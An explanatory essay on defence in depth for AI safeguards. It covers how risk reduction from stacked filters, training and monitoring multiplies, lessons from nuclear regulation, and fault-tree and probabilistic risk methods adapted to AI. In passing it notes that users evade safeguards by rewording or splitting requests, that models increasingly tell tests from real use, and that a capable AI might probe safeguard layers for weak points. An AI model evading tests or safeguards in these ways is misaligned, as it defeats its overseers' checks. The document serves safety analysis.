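# Layered AI safeguards and measured risk reduction

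## Safeguards, layers and the risk each one removes

In AI safety, a safeguard, often called a "mitigation", is any measure meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Companies that build general-purpose AI, the kind of multi-task model behind chatbots and coding agents, use many safeguards at once. They filter the data a model learns from, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, test it before release, put more filters around it and then monitor how people use it. Engineers call this layered approach defence in depth, and it is meant to keep safety from depending on any one layer.

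Developers stack safeguards because each one fails some of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts. Users can sometimes get round them by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Another layer may catch what the first one misses. Determining how much risk each layer removes is harder, and first requires a few definitions.

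### Risk and what is left of it

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Bengio and colleagues define it this way, and so does *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), which takes its wording from the European Union's AI Act. When both parts are numbers, multiplying them gives the expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that injures 500 people has an expected harm of half an injury a year. A steady rate of one injury every two years has the same expected harm, but few people would treat the two alike, which is a reason to show probability and severity separately.

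*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, splits the calculation further. For harm that begins with a technical failure, it amounts to:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{failure and harm}]$$

The middle term is the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the last is how bad that harm is on average. A safeguard can act on any of the three terms. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests lowers the first, a filter that blocks the model's bad answer lowers the second, and a stockpile of vaccines lowers the third. Each term requires different evidence: failure rates under stated operating conditions, tests that start from a failure and check whether harm follows, and data on consequences. The formula leaves out harm from people misusing a system that works as its makers intended.

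These probabilities are hard to interpret unless they are specified as per attempt or per attacker. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that 50% failure rate per attacker would correspond to roughly 7% per attempt. The same safeguard therefore looks stronger when a developer quotes the per-attempt figure.

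Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied all its safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the developer assesses the risk, applies safeguards, assesses again, and repeats these steps until the remaining risk is acceptable or the developer halts the release.

Some researchers use the term "residual risk" more narrowly, for one safeguard at a time. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in business settings, defines the residual risk of a guardrail (a check on what the agent does) as the fraction of risky cases in which the forbidden action still goes through. This failure rate is useful, but measuring risk also requires knowing how many risky cases will arise and how bad they would be. The test also counts how often the guardrail interferes with harmless work, which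 is necessary because a guardrail could reach zero residual risk by blocking everything.

Marginal risk reduction is the fall in risk from adding one safeguard to those already in place. "Marginal risk" has a different meaning in much of the AI literature. Bengio and colleagues use it for the extra risk that a new model brings, beyond what existing models and other technologies pose.

### Product safeguards and process safeguards

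Some safeguards are built into the product, such as filtered training data, refusal training and output filters. Others are working practices, such as review boards, red-team exercises (in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses), documentation and incident reporting. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its catalogue between technical measures that secure a system or constrain a model's behaviour and operational processes such as releasing a model in stages.

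Some safeguards reduce risk directly and others indirectly. An output filter acts on the harmful answer itself. Documentation works indirectly, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, by giving other people information that they may or may not act on. Incident reporting does not prevent the first incident, but it can limit further harm and lead to repairs. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any observable response.

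One could in principle measure how often a filter fails, but it is much less clear what a review board's failure rate would be. A board affects risk through the changes it brings about, and a red team removes no risk if nobody acts on its findings.

The distinction is not always clear. Monitoring software is part of the product, but Ziosi and colleagues class its main function as detection and escalation, so its value depends on timely intervention after an alarm. Gipiškis and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a risk management measure broadly, as one designed to lower risk "either when applied alone or in combination with other measures". This definition covers almost everything a careful company does, including measures that would achieve nothing alone.

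### From training data to the wider society

Bengio and colleagues list several dozen safeguards, from the choice of training data to public health. This section follows one case through them, that of a person who wants an AI model's help in making a biological weapon.

Developers can intervene earliest in the data, by removing material on dangerous biology before training so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering limits broad domains of knowledge better than it limits narrow behaviours. It is especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, because removing harmful examples from the data can be ten times more effective at preventing malicious retraining than adding defences later. But filtering huge datasets is expensive and error-prone, and it can also remove some useful knowledge.

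During training, most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. They also use adversarial training, constructing attacks that trick the model into helping and then training it to refuse them. This works best on attacks that somebody has already thought of. One crowdsourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

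Before release, developers use capability evaluations to measure whether a model has dangerous knowledge or skills, and red teams look for ways past its defences. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Any reduction in risk came from those protections rather than from the tests themselves. A clean test result is weak evidence of safety, because red teams miss vulnerabilities and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

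Once the model is in service, filters screen what users ask and what the model answers. Bengio and colleagues rate these filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. A company can also check who its customers are before giving them access to riskier capabilities. Developers can sandbox agents, which act on computers as well as answering questions, by cutting them off from the internet or from parts of the file system, though this makes the agents less useful.

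After release, the company monitors for signs of malicious intent across a user's interactions and can close the account. Some misuse remains hard to detect, such as when a person spreads a task over several innocent-looking conversations. Incident reports are also part of this stage.

The last layer is outside the AI company. Firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, early detection networks can spot an outbreak, and governments can stockpile vaccines and antibiotics. These measures would also work against an attacker who never used an AI model, so it is hard to say how much they reduce the risk from AI in particular. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on that question.

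An AI safeguard's place in the sequence of layers is a poor guide to how much risk it removes. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, ranks inherently safe design first, protective guards second and instructions to the user last, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. Ziosi and colleagues order AI safeguards similarly, from data outwards, but doubt that the earlier ones are always more effective. Filtering the data seems able to keep a model ignorant of complex science, but it does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

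### How layers multiply

Suppose that an attempt at harm has to get past several safeguards in turn. Each has some probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when something calls on it. Write this as $p_1$ for the first safeguard, $p_2$ for the second, and so on. If the safeguards fail independently, so that the failure of one has no bearing on whether the next fails, then:

$$\text{residual harm} = \text{unmitigated harm} \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

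Unmitigated harm is what would happen with no safeguards at all.

Layering looks very powerful when the failure rates of the safeguards are multiplied together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases, far less often than the single technique. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) uses the same rule to score the ways AI benchmarks can mislead, so two fixes that each halve the likelihood of a problem reduce it to a quarter of its original level.

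The rule depends on two assumptions. One is that the layers fail independently, and Bengio and colleagues include independence in their definition of defence in depth as "multiple layers of independent safeguards". If two layers share a weakness, the probability to use for the second is its chance of failing *given that the first has already failed*, which can be far higher than $p_2$.

The other assumption, that every attempt meets every layer, is often false. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, treats layers as complementary, each aimed at a different kind of failure. Checks on an agent's actions cannot fully neutralise an attack that corrupts the information the agent takes in. Likewise, a filter on a company's chat service does not affect someone who runs a downloaded model at home. If only one safeguard covers a route to harm, the chance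 that an attempt gets through on that route is that safeguard's failure rate, however many safeguards cover other routes.

An invented example shows what the formula implies when both assumptions hold. Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts a year that would each cause the same harm if nothing stopped them. Safeguard A stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, B stops 50% and C stops 80%. A lets 100 through, B halves those to 50, and C stops four-fifths of the 50, which leaves 10:

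$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 10$$

The order makes no difference to the final 10. It makes a great deal of difference to how much each safeguard appears to contribute.

| Safeguard | Share it stops | Attempts stopped if it stands alone | Attempts stopped if added after the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 900 | 90 |
| B | 50% | 500 | 10 |
| C | 80% | 800 | 40 |

C stops 800 attempts if it stands alone but only 40 if it comes after A and B. It stops 80% of whatever reaches it in both cases, but fewer attempts reach it after A and B. If A fails, 500 attempts get past B, and C stops 400 of them. The risk C removes therefore depends on which other safeguards are in place and working. Neither column shows how to divide the credit among the three safeguards. Together they stop 990 attempts, while the figures for standing alone add up to 2,200 and those for coming last add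 up to 140.

The same reduction in harm can sound large or small depending on how it is described. Adding C last cuts the remaining harm to a fifth of its previous level, but stops only 40 of the original 1,000 attempts. Whether C is worth adding depends on what those attempts are, since stopping 40 attempts to start an epidemic matters far more than stopping 40 spam campaigns.

### The dispute

Real developers can seldom draw up that table, because they know which safeguards they have but rarely what each one contributes. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and noted that computer scientists cannot yet give the robust, quantifiable assurances common in mature safety-critical industries. Companies publish frontier safety frameworks that describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, but these frameworks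 typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

People disagree about how much it matters to measure the risk each layer removes. Some would keep adding layers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* holds that agents need protection at most or all stages, and that the known weaknesses of one layer are a reason to add protection elsewhere, not to leave that layer out. Others want to measure each layer's effect because safeguards cost money and some may do almost nothing. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that for small companies whose models pose no risk to society at large, a minimal reduction in risk may not justify the expense. A third group would rather judge the whole system, through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. A fourth would make certain layers compulsory and use risk estimates to decide what else to add. Ziosi and colleagues raise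 a difficulty that applies to all four approaches, which is that numbers make risks easier to compare and add up but can also give a false sense of precision.

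## The case for adding layers without measuring each one

People who would keep adding layers can value measurement and still think a developer has good reason, in some cases, to add a safeguard before anyone knows how much risk it removes. Nuclear regulators added safeguards this way for about thirty years, and their record is probably the best evidence for this view.

### From trenches to reactors

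Wellock (2016), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces defence in depth to the First World War. The French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches, so that an enemy who broke the front line would meet another. In the Second World War, the people responsible for the first plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, feared an explosive release of radiation and set up "lines of defense" against it. These included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a backup for the backup shutdown system. That last backup, nicknamed the "last ditch", would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives.

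After the war, safety committees at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, sorted these defences into features that made a reactor inherently safe, physical barriers such as containment buildings, and active systems for shutdown and cooling. Wellock writes that experts disagreed about which mattered most, with some looking mainly at the barriers and others giving weight to all three and to how people ran the plant. The commission did not wait for them to agree. In its 1957 study of major reactor accidents, it already expected safety criteria to require several lines of defence, according to *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016). The phrase "defence in depth" seems to date from 1958, and in 1965 the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, used it in a letter to Congress about civilian reactors.

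Drouin and colleagues reviewed about sixty years of official documents. For the first thirty years, regulators described defence in depth purely in terms of barriers and layers. They began using risk estimates to strengthen or relax particular layers only in the mid-1990s, as the methods matured. An AI developer who adds safeguards without knowing what each one contributes is therefore in roughly the position of a reactor designer in 1965. The reactor designer was slightly better off, because they could at least calculate how much pressure a containment building would withstand.

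### The five levels

Early versions of the scheme had three levels. The present five first appeared in a 1988 publication of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Yllera notes in *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (2017). An IAEA advisory group explained them at length in the agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). A pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor shows how the levels work together.

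Level 1 is prevention. Engineers choose proven materials, build the pipe stronger than it needs to be, and train the staff who will maintain it. At level 2, instruments detect a fault, and control systems or operators bring the plant back to normal. If the pipe breaks anyway, the plant has a kind of accident its designers planned for, and level 3 provides emergency cooling and backup power to prevent damage to the core. If those systems fail too, level 4 begins, and staff try to stop the accident from getting worse and keep the containment building intact, using whatever they have, including any source of fresh water. Level 5 is the emergency response outside the plant, such as sheltering, evacuation and control of food.

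The advisory group attached strict rules to this scheme. Operators may not justify running a plant with one element missing by pointing to the others. Designers may not use the emergency measures of level 4 to excuse a poor design at an earlier level. Authorities must keep their evacuation plans even if they expect never to need them. The group also wanted the levels to be independent of one another, which is demanding, but it did not ask for a figure for each level. It wrote that design proceeds "without explicit consideration of probabilities", with probabilistic studies as a complement that helps to find weak points.

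Defence in depth had its worst test at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami undermined its first four levels together. Senior regulators reviewed the accident in *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), a booklet from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. They concluded that the concept remained valid and that plants needed to apply it better. In 2024 the IAEA's advisory group still called it a fundamental principle for every type of nuclear installation. Supporters can fairly cite this as the considered judgement of people who had seen the layers fail. A sceptic might answer that no accident could ever count against the idea if every failure is blamed on poor implementation.

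### How the idea reached AI

AI safety researchers have increasingly adopted defence in depth because they accept that no single technique guarantees safety, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the approach with a "Swiss cheese diagram", in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. They compare this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut the risk of infection substantially although none works every time. Their slices include technical measures as well as organisational and societal ones, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. They expect the approach to help less with systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, than with accidents and misuse.

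AI companies have also adopted defence in depth, and several refer to it by name in their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic put layers of filters around its Claude Opus 4 model to stop people from using it to make weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced similar plans.

The frameworks also show how a company decides it needs another layer. OpenAI's, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, requires safeguards once a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Google DeepMind's sets capability levels with earlier alert thresholds. Both base the decision on what the model can do, and neither requires the company to show first what its existing safeguards let through. Developers do commonly commit to some analysis of the remaining risk afterwards.

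The research organisation Rethink Priorities went furthest in this direction. For a project on catastrophic AI failures, it asked the public to help compile "a very long list" of possible layers and encouraged speculative suggestions.

### Why add a layer that nobody has measured?

One reason to add layers without measuring each one is that nobody can measure protection against a failure that nobody has thought of. Drouin's *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* says the layers compensate for imperfect knowledge, because the unexpected may still happen after engineers have planned for every accident they can conceive of. Drouin and colleagues quote the NRC staff's conclusion from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that unanticipated interactions between systems and operators, and undetected shared causes of failure, limit how far anyone can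 trust any one level of prevention.

The IAEA's advisers also listed things that probabilistic studies handle badly, including software reliability, some kinds of human error, and the influence of organisation and safety culture. An AI company's safeguards consist largely of software and organisation, so the list covers much of what the company would want to measure.

This argument favours layers that work regardless of how the earlier ones failed. A containment building holds radioactive material in whether a pump, a pipe or an operator failed first. Similarly, a DNA manufacturer that screens its orders can stop an attacker regardless of which trick got the recipe out of the model. A second filter trained on the same known attacks as the first offers much less protection against unforeseen attacks.

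Another reason to add layers is that investing more in a single defence brings diminishing returns. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD points out that a thousandth nuclear warhead adds far less to deterrence than a tenth did, so a country with money left over should probably spend it on some other defence. Different layers also use people with different skills. Microbiologists and policy specialists can both help to prevent a pandemic, but in different jobs. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship with four reasonably reliable engines, which is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one engine, however good.

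But layers have diminishing returns as well. In the invented example in the previous section, safeguard C stopped 800 attempts when used alone and 40 when placed last. Whether to spend the next dollar on adding a layer or improving an existing one depends on how quickly each kind of return diminishes, which someone has to estimate at least roughly.

The IAEA's advisers made a further argument that seems underused in the AI debate. If a plant has several independent levels, each one needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can observe moderate failure rates directly. Suppose that a company wants no more than one dangerous request in a million to succeed. A single safeguard would have to fail no more than once in a million tries, and testers would need millions of trials to confirm it. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in a hundred tries would reach the same target:

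$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

A few hundred trials would give a fair idea of whether each layer was near its rate. This is a good argument for adding layers if they really are independent. But it is an odd reason not to measure them, since it implies that layering lets us measure with fewer trials.

Then there is the cost of waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed in the meantime. Some simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows why an unproven safeguard can still be a good buy. Suppose that misuse of a model causes an expected \$500 million of harm a year. Engineers think that a new filter has a one-in-ten chance of cutting this harm by a fifth, and that otherwise it will do nothing. The expected saving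 is:

$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times \$500\text{ million} = \$10\text{ million a year}$$

If the filter costs \$2 million a year, the company should install it, even though it will most likely turn out to be useless.

I find this the most persuasive of the arguments, with two reservations.

The calculation still depends on rough guesses, including the one-in-ten figure. If the possible harm is large enough, the calculation will justify almost any safeguard, which makes it a poor guide to choosing between them. The other half of the dilemma Bengio and colleagues describe is that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

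### Ranking safeguards without numbers

Engineers can decide what to do first even without figures. The best-known ranking is in ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which puts inherently safe design first, then guards, then information for users. Guards are for hazards that designers cannot reasonably remove by changing the product itself, and a warning may not replace either a design change or a guard.

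The designer of a machine with a blade first asks whether the machine could do its job without an exposed blade. If it could not, the designer fits a cover, and perhaps an emergency stop button, and only then writes a warning in the manual. This order puts the measures most likely to keep working first. The IAEA's advisers put prevention first for a similar reason. Once a nuclear plant has left its normal state, its behaviour and the effect of any remedy are harder to predict.

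Leaving dangerous material out of an AI model's training data is the closest equivalent to inherently safe design. Filters correspond to guards, and a usage policy corresponds to the warning in a manual. Ziosi and colleagues give Guide 51 priority over more general risk standards because it deals specifically with preventing harm to people. However, they doubt that earlier AI safeguards always work better.

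A company can also check for gaps without measuring each layer. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes a method for specifying, at each of the five levels, what could challenge the safety functions and by what mechanism. An AI company could do the same and might find that it has four safeguards against a malicious customer and none against a thief who copies the model.

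A ranking gives only an order, so it cannot show whether a third filter is worth having or how much filtering would make up for a weakness in the training data. Guide 51 still calls for measurement. It requires designers to estimate the risk from each hazard and keep reducing it until it is tolerable, and it recommends that standards include tests of whether the measures work. It also tells standards writers to make sure that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one, so an added layer cannot be assumed harmless.

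### When more layers do not help

OscarD had only ever heard people praise defence in depth, and wrote the Forum essay because that seemed suspicious. Its main objection is that an intelligent attacker, unlike a flood, can probe each layer and aim at its weakest point. A government's hackers may know of flaws that nobody has repaired yet, so any number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would be useless against them, and one highly secure layer would be better. A capable enough AI system might be this kind of opponent.

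A commenter who knew the term from safety engineering replied that many weak barriers and one strong barrier are not the only options, and that there should be more than one barrier because even one that looks excellent may fail. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, and money spent on a fifth layer can't be used to strengthen the first. That seems right, so the dispute depends on facts about particular layers.

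The essay also contains part of the reply to its own objection. A layer that cannot stop an attacker may still cause delay, raise the alarm or make the attack more expensive. This can matter more than it sounds. Suppose that a filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests and an attacker makes ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Adding a monitor that never blocks requests, but has a 50% chance of closing the attacker's account each time another layer blocks one, lowers the attacker's probability of success to about 18%, because the attacker often loses the account early. Most of that benefit disappears if the attacker can open a new account in a minute. Against a persistent attacker, the layers most worth adding are therefore often those that limit the number of attempts.

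Two other worries in the essay are harder to answer. More layers make a system more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit and makes mistakes in the safety argument more likely. Nuclear operators deal with this by reviewing each safety modification for side effects and retesting the equipment, at some expense. OscarD also fears that researchers may build many small defences because the central problem, aligning a superintelligent system with its makers' intentions, seems too hard. Adding layers doesn't resolve that worry, although OscarD does not ask anyone to stop building them.

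### Layers that fail unnoticed

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who spent decades studying industrial accidents, argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal happened because whole organisations had drifted towards the edge of what was safe under pressure to cut costs, not because several independent failures happened to coincide.

His clearest case is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had all reduced the ship's stability. Time pressure, standing orders and a transfer to a different port had changed how the crew docked and left port. People in different departments had each made a saving that made sense for their own work. None of them could see all of these changes, or judge the state of defences that also depended on other people's decisions.

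Layers make this drift harder to notice. Drivers in heavy traffic correct their mistakes quickly because they see the results at once. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's argument, explains that in a system with redundant defences, breaking one has no visible effect, so the defences can deteriorate unnoticed until some ordinary variation sets off an accident. The psychologist James Reason likewise thought that elaborate defences had largely protected many technologies against single failures but had also made them opaque.

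If three independent safeguards each let through one attempt in ten, and there are 100 attempts a year, harm occurs about once in ten years. If one safeguard stops working, harm occurs about once a year, and if two stop working, about ten times a year. A company could lose one safeguard and see nothing unusual for months. This might happen in an AI system when an update disables an output filter but the model, because of its refusal training, still refuses most of the requests the filter would have caught.

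The reply to Rasmussen is to test each layer regularly, which the nuclear industry built into defence in depth. The IAEA's advisers wanted engineers to design equipment so that staff could test it in service, under its real working load where possible. They also wanted operators to investigate minor incidents for hidden weaknesses, especially any that could affect more than one level.

How often a layer needs testing depends on how often it breaks. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests, it stays hidden for half the interval on average. A filter that breaks once in ten years and is tested yearly is therefore out of action about 5% of the time. With monthly tests, that falls to about 0.4%.

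Testers have to test each layer separately. If a red team attacks only the complete system, a working layer can hide a broken one, so testers also need to feed dangerous text straight into the output filter. Working practices need drills, like those nuclear authorities hold for their emergency plans. An AI company could plant a false warning in its monitoring system to see whether it reaches someone with the power to act.

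Regular testing largely answers the worry about silent decay, but it changes the case for adding layers without measuring each one, because a developer who tests every layer is already measuring whether each safeguard still does its job. That is much easier to find out than how much risk would return if the company removed the safeguard, and a supporter of adding layers can demand regular tests without waiting for an estimate of that risk. However, Rasmussen's cost pressure also applies to the tests, and a company can easily cut one that has found nothing for three years.

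## The case for measuring what each safeguard contributes

A filter can pass its monthly test for years without anyone knowing how much harm would follow if the company switched it off. People who favour measurement think developers should justify each safeguard by stating how much it reduces risk. A developer who cannot do this, even roughly, does not know whether the safeguard is worth having or whether the whole set of safeguards is enough.

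In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies add safeguards according to what a model can do without measuring the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce that risk or show that they suffice. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite a contrasting example from aviation. American rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of non-stop flight for a single aircraft). With a target like this, an engineer can work out how much more protection is needed and when to stop adding it.

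The methods in the AI proposals come from nuclear power and the chemical industry. They are easiest to understand using the example of a chemical plant, where the parts are few and familiar.

### Fault trees and event trees

Suppose a vessel holds chemicals that give off heat as they react, and cooling water keeps the temperature down. If the cooling fails, pressure builds and the vessel may burst. The plant has two layers of protection. An alarm prompts an operator to stop the reaction, and a pair of relief valves lets gas out before the pressure gets too high. The figures in this example are invented.

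To build a fault tree, an analyst writes a failure at the top, lists what could cause it, then lists what could cause each of those things, and continues until the causes are simple enough to have known failure rates. Causes are connected by gates, which show whether any one of them is enough to produce the event above (an OR gate) or all of them have to happen (an AND gate).

The alarm layer has an OR gate. It fails if the temperature sensor is broken (a probability of 0.02), if the horn is broken (0.01) or if the operator does not react in time (0.07). If these are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

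$$1 - (0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.93) \approx 0.1$$

The relief valves have an AND gate, because either valve can let out enough gas by itself. If each sticks one time in ten, independently of the other, both stick one time in a hundred:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

Even before anyone puts numbers on a fault tree, analysts can use it to find the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the failure at the top of the tree. A broken sensor is enough to defeat the alarm layer, and two stuck valves are enough to defeat the relief layer. If both valves sit on one pipe that can block, a blockage alone would also defeat the relief layer, and the figure of 0.01 is too low.

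An event tree runs forwards in time from an initiating event, here the loss of cooling, and branches at each layer according to whether the layer works. In this example, the cooling fails once every ten years on average, and there are three possible endings.

| Alarm and operator | Relief valves | What happens | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | The operator stops the reaction | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
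| Fail | Work | The plant vents gas | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| Fail | Fail | The vessel bursts | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |

The three frequencies add up to the original 0.1. The tree also shows that the alarm protects against both venting and bursting, while the valves protect only against bursting, which they do by venting gas about once a century. A single failure rate would hide this difference between the layers.

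Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines fault trees and event trees. Fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches of the event trees. The analyst repeats this for every initiating event that seems to matter and adds up the results. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), PRA was first used on a large scale in the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

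### Layer of protection analysis

A full PRA takes a lot of work, so chemical engineers often use a shortcut called layer of protection analysis. They follow only the path through the event tree on which every layer fails, and they round the figures to powers of ten.

The engineer picks one bad outcome and one cause, estimates how often the cause occurs, and decides which layers deserve credit for stopping it. Multiplying the frequency of the cause by each layer's probability of failure on demand gives the frequency of the outcome. For the vessel:

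$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

This is one burst in 10,000 years. If the company's target is 0.00001 a year, or one in 100,000 years, the plant misses it by a factor of ten. It needs one more layer that cuts the risk tenfold, such as an automatic shutdown system that fails no more than one time in ten. A layer that cut the risk a thousandfold would also meet the target, but the company might do better to buy the cheaper tenfold layer and spend the savings on a different hazard. People who keep adding layers without this calculation have no equivalent way to decide that they have enough.

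The target should cover all causes of a burst combined. If three unrelated faults could each burst the vessel once in 100,000 years, the total rate is three times the target, even though each calculation looks fine on its own.

Much of the skill is in deciding which layers to count. A layer counts only if it is specific, independent, dependable and auditable. A specific layer can prevent this particular outcome by itself, so a relief valve counts only if it is big enough for this reaction. An independent layer cannot be disabled by the initiating event or by the failure of another counted layer. A dependable layer has a known probability of failure, usually no higher than one in ten. An auditable layer leaves enough evidence, in test results and maintenance records, for someone else to check that probability.

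Independence is often the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that the cooling failed because the sensor controlling the water supply stuck at a normal reading. If the alarm uses the same sensor, it will stay silent, so the engineer gives it no credit. The calculation becomes:

$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ per year}$$

The plant now needs a hundredfold reduction instead of a tenfold one, although nobody has removed any equipment.

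Engineers normally give no separate credit to training, written procedures or warning signs either, which affect the result through other figures. Better operator training, for example, would lower the 0.07 in the fault tree. Under the same rule, an AI company's review board and usage policy would get no credit of their own, and most of its process safeguards would count only as far as they made a filter or monitor more reliable. An output filter would have a better claim to credit, since testers can attack it and record the results. But its failure rate with ordinary users would be a poor guide to its failure rate against determined attackers, and the company would need evidence that the tricks that defeat the model's refusal training do not also defeat the filter.

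These rules are deliberately strict. A layer without credit may still help, and the engineer has no reason to remove it, but the company cannot use it to argue that the plant has met its target.

### Adapting the method to AI

Classical probabilistic risk assessment works only if analysts can list the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, think it suits language models poorly because they work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues add in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot yet do the same with a neural network.

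The proposed solution is to search for dangers more systematically and to estimate less precisely. Assessors first record facts about the AI system, including its version, intended uses and guardrails. They then work through a long list of its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else fixed, and work out what harm would become possible. They consider harm from dangerous things the system might do well, such as planning an attack, and from useful things it might do badly, such as managing a power station based on a faulty theory of how it works.

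The assessors turn each danger into a chain of steps leading to harm, using fault trees and event trees where these help. They estimate the probability of each step from whatever evidence exists, including test results, theory and expert judgement, and combine the steps. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

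They then assign the scenario a likelihood band and a severity band. Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten. The six severity bands run from at least one death, or \$10 million of damage, up to at least 500 million deaths. A standard table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. For instance, a scenario scores 5 if it would kill at least 700 people and has between a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-100 chance of happening during the assessment period. The final report card gives the highest level in each part of the catalogue, because a serious scenario would be hidden if it were averaged with many minor ones.

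When Wisakanto and colleagues described the framework, it was an alpha-version spreadsheet in its first user tests, so their main result was a procedure for others to apply. Reviewers from high-risk industries liked that it breaks complicated scenarios into steps and requires assessors to write down their uncertainty. They asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start.

In the framework, assessors list safeguards among their assumptions about the system and use evidence about those safeguards when they estimate a step. For example, if a red team gets past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts, assessors would consider how closely the test resembled the scenario, then treat the result as partial evidence about the step in which a user evades the system's safety rules. Bayesian statistics offer a formal way to do this. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*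 (2025) explains that an analyst can use an expert's initial estimate as a starting belief and revise it after a new evaluation.

The broad bands make it hard to see what one safeguard contributes. Suppose a dangerous capability exists with probability 0.5, somebody tries to misuse it with probability 0.2, and an unblocked attempt causes mass harm with probability 0.05. Without a filter, the scenario has a probability of 0.005. If a filter lets through 30% of attempts, the probability drops to 0.0015. Both figures lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so the risk level does not change, even though the filter has removed 70% of the risk. If an unblocked attempt caused mass harm with probability 0.02 instead, the same filter would reduce the scenario's probability from 0.002 to 0.0006. This crosses the 1 in 1,000 boundary, so the 700-death scenario would drop from level 5 to level 4.

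At the top of the scale, even a tenfold reduction in probability can leave the score unchanged. A globally catastrophic scenario scores 9 whether its probability is above 1 in 10 or between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

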